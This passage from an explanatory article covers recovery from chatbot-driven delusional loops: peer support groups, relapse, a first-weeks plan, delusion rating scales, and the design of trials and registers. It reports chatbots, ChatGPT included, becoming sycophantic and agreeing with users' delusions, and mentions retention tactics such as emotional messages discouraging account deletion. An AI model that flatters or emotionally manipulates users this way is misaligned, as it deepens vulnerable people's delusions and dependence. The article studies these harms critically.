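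Group members also describe relief from shame. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after his delusion ended, and when he wrote about it on public forums, people told him it was his own fault. In the group, a newcomer meets people who believed equally strange things and are plainly not stupid. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly says in 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups* that people who identify with others' losses learn to feel empathy for themselves.

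The group also offers company when someone might otherwise open a chatbot. The Hustle reports that members are online around the clock to help prevent relapse. Many of their posts are unrelated to AI, such as pictures of pets and meals or reminders to go to the gym. Some members make art together every week.

James also values disagreement and having to wait for a reply, neither of which he got from ChatGPT. A Discord server where someone is always awake somewhat conflicts with the waiting, because constant availability was one of the features that made the chatbot hard to leave, and members who stay up all night on the server still lose sleep. The server is probably still better than the chatbot, since people argue back and eventually go to bed.

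These are the members' own explanations, and nobody has tested which of them matters most, or whether the group works for some other reason.

### Support for relatives

On the night the retired woman sat at the top of the stairs while her son screamed in the basement, Dex was texting her. He had first contacted her when she joined the group. He couldn't treat her son or judge from a distance how dangerous the situation was, but he knew what it was like to lose someone to a chatbot, which few of her friends would have known. Harrison Dupré doesn't report what happened to the son, so the case is evidence only that the mother felt helped.

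Relatives may need this support for months. Marie, whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot, told NPR that with the group she doesn't have to wonder whether her friend or her husband is tired of hearing about it. Another member, whose wife believes she talks to spirits through ChatGPT, told Futurism that the chatbot would readily agree with him too if he asked whether she was ill. He trusts a farmer in Maine and a woman in Belgium more, because they have lived through something similar.

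A relative who hears only from other families who share his view of the problem may come to blame the chatbot for everything, including an illness or an unhappy marriage that began before the user started talking to it. A clinician who has met the user can sometimes correct this.

### Relapse and the missing evaluation

"Relapse" can mean that a false belief returns, or only that someone starts using the chatbot again after deciding to stop. Brooks seems to mean both when he describes people who join the group while still "half in it", go back, and then return to the group after three days, a week or ten days. When someone disappears, the moderators get in touch to make sure they know they can come back. This seems sensible, because someone ashamed of a relapse may otherwise hide it.

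Brooks doesn't say how many people return, and the group can't easily find out what happened to those who don't. Some may have recovered and lost interest, while others may still be in a harmful loop.

The group's successes are self-reported. Moderators and members told Harrison Dupré that they had pulled several people back from the edge of a breakdown, and Brisson and Brooks say they do best with people who already have doubts. The group may help these people recover, or they might have recovered anyway. The video screening makes it harder to tell which, because it selects for people who are already doing better.

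No independent evaluation of the group's support appears to exist. Moore and colleagues obtained some of the chat logs they studied through the Human Line Project, and Morrin and colleagues, who included Brisson, analysed reports sent to its website. Neither team compared people who joined the group with similar people who didn't.

The group's leaders are also not neutral about what caused the harm. Brooks, the project's first employee, is suing OpenAI. Brisson says his first reaction to his uncle's illness was that this would be "the next mass tort", and the project connects people with lawyers as well as mental health professionals. Newcomers should know this, though it doesn't make the group's companionship less useful. Brisson also told The Hustle that he could fund the project himself for about another year and a half, so it would be risky to rely on the group as one's only support.

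### Dependence without delusion

Many people who want to leave a chatbot never believed it was conscious or brilliant. 404 Media describes several Reddit forums where they help each other, including one for Character.AI users that had more than 800 members in 2025. Another has a weekly thread where people report how they are doing. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, an older support group, now accepts people who say they are addicted to AI. Several users turned to such groups after a therapist did not take them seriously.

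People in these accounts often go back to chatbots after quitting. A web developer in Michigan said he could stay away for a week or two, "and then it's like a light switch gets flipped". Another user kept deleting ChatGPT and reinstalling it a day or so later. A teenager deleted Character.AI in late 2023, came back about a year later for a few months, then deleted it again. Companies can make leaving harder. One user received emails written as messages from chatbot characters, and people who tried to delete a Character.AI account saw a warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

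*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people describing their own compulsive use, all written before May 2025. In 125 entries the person was absorbed in role-play with fictional characters, in 86 they were attached to a chatbot companion, and in 13 they could not stop asking questions. The rest did not clearly fit any of these patterns. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 described relapse, but Shen and colleagues also counted people who had never managed to cut down, so this is not a relapse rate.

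Seventy-nine entries said whether a recovery strategy had helped. The table shows the main results.

| Strategy | Type of use | Helpful | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing or quitting | All types | 13 | 15 |
| Substitute activities and hobbies | Role-play | 18 | 1 |
| Spending time with people | Companionship | 4 | 0 |
| Spending time with people | Role-play | 0 | 3 |

The even split for quitting does not mean that it fails half the time, because someone who deletes the app and never thinks of it again has little reason to post on a recovery forum. Also, some people who called quitting unhelpful meant that they had been unable to stop, so quitting is partly a goal that a hobby can help people reach.

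The substitutes that worked for role-players tended to offer something similar to the chatbot. People wrote stories, drew, played games or role-played with other people. One user suggested that someone whose characters were chefs should try cooking. Friends may also have helped companion users by replacing what the chatbot had provided. One of these users deleted the app, got back in touch with old friends and made new ones.

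The figures for human contact come from only seven entries. If the type of use made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that all four favourable entries came from companion users. Shen and colleagues looked at several strategies and types of use, which made it more likely that a pattern like this would appear somewhere by chance. Their results also come from dependent users, so they may not apply to someone who has just lost what they believed was a mission to save the world.

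In a second study of Reddit posts, *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, relapse, recovery and support were the main theme of 12.9% of the posts classified. Language models sorted the posts, and the study did not measure which strategies worked. Some users said they were still distressed after they stopped using AI.

### A plan for the first weeks

The plan below is for someone who has mostly come out of a loop and is not in danger. Anyone who has had psychosis or mania should agree on it with a clinician, since a relapse of either may need treatment no matter how little they use a chatbot. Nobody appears to have tested any part of the plan in a trial with people leaving a chatbot loop.

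| Part | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Keep a fixed bedtime and leave the phone in another room | Case reports link lost sleep to onset and relapse |
| Memory and chat history | Save a copy elsewhere, then delete old chats, stored memory and personal instructions | Expert opinion and the timing of reported cases |
| Limits on use | Take a complete break, or allow only a short list of practical tasks | Mixed reports from dependent users |
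| Something in its place | Plan an activity for the usual chatbot hours | Favourable reports, mostly from role-players |
| A person to call | Name one for the day and one for the night | Members' accounts and a few Reddit entries |
| Early signs of return | Write them down and give a copy to someone trusted | Case reports and moderators' experience |

In two of the published cases that Aquilina and colleagues list, the person was short of sleep before or around when the delusions appeared. Morrin and colleagues found lost sleep in 15.7% of the Human Line reports, but the form for relatives had no question about it, so the true share may be higher. Protecting sleep takes few resources and is good for health anyway, so it makes sense to start there even without a trial.

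**Memory and chat history.** Harvard psychiatrist John Torous told CBS News that resetting a chatbot's memory can reduce the risk of attachment by making its replies less personal. Small and other members link their loops to ChatGPT's expanded memory in April 2025. Most Human Line reports that give a date for the harm put its start between April and September of that year. But ChatGPT also became more sycophantic that April, and the number of users was growing, so the timing cannot show that memory was responsible. Someone who wants to save old chats for a doctor or lawyer can have a relative keep them, so that he is less likely to reread them alone at night.

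**Limits on use.** A complete break is simpler to follow than partial limits, and Brooks and Brisson have both largely stopped using AI, but not everyone may need one. A man interviewed in Ecstatic Integration's *Tuesday late brunch* believes he had AI psychosis but says ChatGPT has since helped his recovery. He also says that being forced to spend time with people in treatment had begun to reverse his isolation. This is only one case, and he describes AI as one of many problems he had at the time. Someone who needs a chatbot for work can write down the permitted tasks and rule out discussing the old belief, their health and their relationships. They should also turn off notifications and marketing emails.

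**Replacement activities.** The man with the gravity theory used to work on it from ten at night until two in the morning. If he deletes the app and plans nothing, he will have four empty hours each night. A physics forum would be a poor substitute, because he could rebuild the theory there. He might do better with a hobby unrelated to gravity that still gives him the pleasure of making things, preferably with other people, such as repairing bicycles with a neighbour.

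He can call his sister during the day, but she has a job and needs to sleep. For nights, he could choose a friend who works late or use a support group's Discord chat. They should agree in advance that wanting to open the chatbot again is reason enough to call, and that he doesn't have to explain the theory. If he is thinking of suicide, he should call a crisis line or emergency services, since a volunteer on Discord may not answer.

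**Early signs of return.** He and his sister can draw up this list while he is well. It might include:

- sleeping less, or using a chatbot after the agreed hour;
- reinstalling the app without telling anyone;
- speaking of the chatbot as someone he misses or has let down;
- bringing back the old theory under a new name;
- avoiding the people he agreed to call.

Torous suggests that anyone who starts to see a chatbot as sentient take a break and come back later. Someone who has already been through a loop would be safer talking to another person before coming back.

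The plan should also cover what happens after a slip. If he opens the chatbot one night, he closes the chat, tells his sister the next morning and returns to the plan, and she doesn't treat the slip as proof that he has learned nothing. If the belief has come back, or he has stopped sleeping, he needs to see a doctor. Recovery may take longer than a few weeks. In the 84 Human Line reports that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, and some of those people were still unwell when their reports were written.

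## Judging whether an intervention worked

A user who stops talking about a delusional belief may have given it up, or he may have learned not to mention it around his family. To tell the difference, someone has to define success before the intervention starts and measure it the same way afterwards. The measures should include how firmly he holds the belief, how much he thinks about it, how much it distresses him and how long he spends with the chatbot. They should also cover whether he has gone back to the people he withdrew from and whether any improvement lasts for months.

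Time spent with the chatbot is the easiest of these outcomes to measure, but also the easiest to misread. In an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026), the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma mentions a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers don't cause the mania, so preventing them wouldn't cure it. Shorter chatbot sessions may likewise be a result of recovery rather than its cause, or the user may have moved to another chatbot.

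The length of the follow-up matters too. The woman Pierre and colleagues treated had no delusions when she went home but relapsed three months after her first episode, so a study that ended at eight weeks would have counted her as a success.

### Two scales for delusions

Many healthy people hold odd beliefs. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which preoccupation, conviction and distress distinguished clinically significant delusions from harmless ones better than the presence of the belief alone. The delusions part of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS) covers all three in six items, each scored from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24. Participants in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* first summarized their belief in one sentence, which keeps later ratings tied to the same belief. The scores below are invented for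 the man with the gravity theory.

| Item | At the start | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of preoccupation | 4 | 1 |
| Duration of preoccupation | 4 | 1 |
| Conviction | 4 | 3 |
| Amount of distress | 1 | 2 |
| Intensity of distress | 1 | 2 |
| Disruption to his life | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **10** |

His total has fallen by almost half, but he still largely believes the theory and is unhappier than before. A study that reports only the total omits both facts. Distress is a particularly poor measure of success for someone who has enjoyed believing he is on a mission to save the world, though it suits someone who thinks people are watching him.

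In *Cognitive behavioural treatment of insomnia in individuals with persistent persecutory delusions*, a clinician gives the PSYRATS ratings after a structured interview. The ratings cover the past week, except for conviction, which is rated as it stands during the interview. *Effect of applying nursing-based cognitive defusion techniques on mindful awareness, cognitive fusion* describes PSYRATS as a self-report questionnaire. An interview seems safer here, because a person without insight may not notice how far the belief has disrupted their life. Interviewers also agree closely in their ratings of delusions, and *A randomised controlled trial of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) for psychosis* gives a reliability of 0.88 or more.

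The Peters Delusions Inventory measures the range of a person's unusual beliefs with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether things on television seem written especially for them. For each yes, the person also rates distress, preoccupation and conviction on five-point scales. Some researchers average these ratings over the endorsed beliefs, which can mislead. Suppose a woman endorses four beliefs and rates her conviction 5, 4, 2 and 1, an average of 3. If she gives up the two she doubted most, the average rises to 4.5, even though she has improved. Researchers should therefore report the number of endorsed beliefs alongside the average.

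### Counting messages in the chat log

Chat logs could add a measure that doesn't depend on what users tell an interviewer. Moore and colleagues' tool rates how well a message fits each code on a scale from 0 to 10, and for most codes a score of 7 or more counts as a match. With a user's consent, a trial could use it to calculate what share of their messages endorse a delusion each week.

Such a count would not fall to zero even if he recovered completely. When Mehta and colleagues compared the model's labels with human judgement, 67% of the user messages that it labelled delusional really were, and it found 80% of those that humans considered delusional. It labelled 15.3% of all user messages this way. If the same error rates hold throughout the logs:

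truly delusional messages = 15.3% × 0.67 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 12.8%

wrongly labelled messages = 15.3% × 0.33 ≈ 5.0%

Of all the messages, 87.2% endorse no delusion, and the model mislabels almost 6% of these as endorsing one. A recovered user would therefore still seem deluded in about one message out of 17. These errors matter less when comparing two groups, since they affect both. Mehta and colleagues warn against using the labels for diagnosis or triage. Message counts also miss a man who stops typing to the chatbot but is still filling notebooks with his theory.

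### Measuring the course and not just the end

Suppose two men start out 100% convinced and end at 20% after twelve weeks. One had dropped to 30% by week four. The other was still at 95% in week eight and had lost his job by then. In a study that measured only the end point, these would look like equal successes.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of chatbot safety tests in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. Most tests grade a single reply or the last reply in a short conversation, often about five turns long, but real spirals can last hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Harm can also build up without any single unsafe reply, through lost sleep, compulsive use and less and less human company. They compare grading only the output to aiming alcohol programmes only at people who are visibly jaundiced.

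One proposal is for researchers to judge the whole dialogue, looking at when a warning sign first appears, how it grows, and whether the chatbot repairs a contradiction when someone challenges it. They could count the turns until the first high-risk sign under different settings, a method borrowed from studies of survival and relapse. They would also check short tests against longer, more realistic conversations.

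Even a perfect analysis of the text would miss the user's state of mind, since a calm person and an agitated one can write the same sentence. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and then to find out how they slept. A trial of an intervention could use the same questions. A yes-or-no measure of recovery would miss the progress of someone who is still convinced but has become willing to look at evidence.

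*The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* gives the example of a person who calls self-harm the only way to stop certain thoughts, then tentatively begins to name alternatives. A filter that checks messages one at a time might flag this conversation even though it is improving.

The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet shown that tracking how a conversation develops improves predictions of harm. Tracking also creates a risk of false positives, since measuring six outcomes weekly for twelve weeks gives researchers 72 chances to find a difference by luck. They should therefore decide in advance which outcome is the main one and when they will assess it.

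### Other explanations for a recovery

Some episodes end on their own. In the survey of 185 reports, a quarter of those that gave a duration described episodes that had lasted six weeks or less, though some people in this group were still unwell. Families also tend to look for help in the worst week, and the following week is usually better whatever they do.

Moore and colleagues deliberately selected harmful passages for the DelusionEval tests on real conversations, so they expected even the model that wrote the original replies to do better on a second try. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet its new replies showed about half as much improvement over them as GPT-5.4's did.

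A user may get better because of a new model rather than the intervention. If a company replaces a flattering model in the same month that a support group starts, the members may improve because the chatbot has stopped agreeing with them. Researchers should record which model each person uses and check its behaviour during the study. The automated judge in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* could help, since it scores whole conversations on 39 dimensions, including how far the chatbot goes along with delusions.

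The effects of treatment and sleep are harder to separate from those of the intervention. They could not be separated in the case reports, such as the one by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, because several things changed at once.

Helpers may also mainly reach people who were about to recover anyway. In an invented example, 100 people are in a loop and 40 of them already have doubts. Within three months, 80% of the doubters and 20% of the convinced recover, whether or not they join a support group. Doubters are much more likely to join, so members recover more often than non-members even though the group has no effect.

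| | Joined | Recovered among those who joined | Did not join | Recovered among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already doubting | 30 | 24 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Still convinced | 10 | 2 (20%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| **Everyone** | **40** | **26 (65%)** | **60** | **18 (30%)** |

Recovery looks more than twice as common among members, and members would sincerely credit the group. A researcher who had measured everyone's doubt at the start could compare equally doubtful members and non-members and see that the group made no difference. But members may also differ from non-members in ways nobody measured, such as having a patient spouse. Random assignment deals with both problems, because chance alone decides who gets help.

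### A trial of peer support

A support group could run such a trial with the people who apply to it. After the usual video call, a computer would assign half of them to join at once and the other half to join eight weeks later. An interviewer who doesn't know who has joined would rate everyone's delusions at the start and again just before the second half joins. In the invented example, 65% of each half would recover, so the trial would show no benefit from joining the group.

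Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list did. Comparing support with a waiting list can overstate its benefit, because people who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere. This design also provides little evidence about relapse after six months, because once everyone is receiving support, the trial can no longer compare support with no support.

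The size of the trial depends on the effect it has to detect. Suppose that 50% of people recover while waiting and 70% recover in the group. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists and want an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one. On a normal curve these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84:

people in each half = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.2

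Rounding up gives 91 people in each half, or 182 in total. If a fifth of participants drop out, the trial has to start with 228. Detecting a smaller benefit takes far more people, such as 385 in each half to distinguish 50% from 60%.

A vague definition of recovery also means the trial needs more people. If interviewers misclassify one person in ten in either direction, true recovery rates of 50% and 70% will be measured as 50% and 66%, and each half of the trial will need 146 people. Raters in the survey of 185 reports often disagreed about who had recovered, so the trial should define recovery beforehand. The definition might require a PSYRATS conviction score of 0 or 1 and no more than slight disruption.

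*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found 28 cases in one hospital's records covering more than three years. At that rate, a single hospital would need about 22 years to find the 182 patients needed to test an intervention, so several hospitals and support groups would have to recruit together.

Even a successful trial's results would apply only to people willing to join a group. To learn about those who are still convinced, researchers could randomly assign relatives to training in LEAP now or later, then compare how the users fare. However, many users would refuse an interview, and a relative who has just finished the course is a biased judge of whether it worked.

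### Is it fair to make people wait?

A serious objection to a waiting list is that someone in a loop can lose a job or a marriage in eight weeks, and a few people in these loops have died. But nobody knows whether the group helps. If it makes some people worse, for example by exposing them to other people's delusions, those who wait are better off. When a group has more applicants than places, some of them must wait anyway, and choosing them by lottery is at least as fair as admitting people in the order they applied.

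People in danger, including those with suicidal thoughts, mania or several nights without sleep, should go straight to treatment and not enter the lottery that decides who waits. Those who wait should keep their doctor and any medication, have a number to call and hear from the researchers every week. Anyone who deteriorates should get help at once. Frequent calls may themselves help, which would make the group's benefit harder to detect, but the safety of the people waiting matters more.

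### Testing warnings inside the product

A company could test a warning much faster. When its monitoring system flags a conversation, the company could randomly show the user either the new notice or the product's usual response. Each user should stay in the same group across chats, since someone who saw the notice yesterday may behave differently today. Suppose half of flagged users normally keep chatting past 2 a.m. and the notice cuts this to 48%. Detecting that change would take about 9,800 users in each group, which is easy for a large chatbot company but not feasible for a hospital.

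The company should also look for harm. Morrin and colleagues point out that psychotherapy tends to have worse results when the ending is imposed, and they compare a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. This is a good reason to test whether refusals hurt chatbot users, though it doesn't prove that they do. A fall in use is not enough to show success. A month later, the company should also ask some users, including some who have left the service, about their beliefs and sleep.

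Morrin and colleagues also suggest supervised experiments that vary a chatbot's sycophancy. For people already in a loop, these should compare the current level with a lower one, because giving vulnerable users a more flattering chatbot could make their delusions worse. Users should consent while they are well, and someone outside the company should be able to stop the trial.

### Registers and studies under way

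A register of suspected cases can include people whom trials miss, although the help they receive is not assigned at random. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians file a short report on each suspected case as it arises and invite the patient to donate transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the reports and transcripts to later admissions, medication changes and self-harm in the patient's health record. By asking everyone the same questions, clinicians would find more cases than the Vanderbilt search of old notes did, and researchers could later recruit trial volunteers from the register. Because chat transcripts and health records are both very private, names should stay separate from the data and researchers should work only in a secure system.

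Recent papers call for such research more often than they report it, and there is little sign so far of a registered trial of any intervention for people in these loops. Both the survey of 185 reports and the London case report by Shah and Morrin recommend following people over time. The closest announced study is a joint project that UCSF and Stanford University planned to launch in 2026. The researchers will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Sarma hopes to find warning signs of a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The study will observe patients without assigning them to different kinds of help, so it may show when to intervene but not which intervention works.
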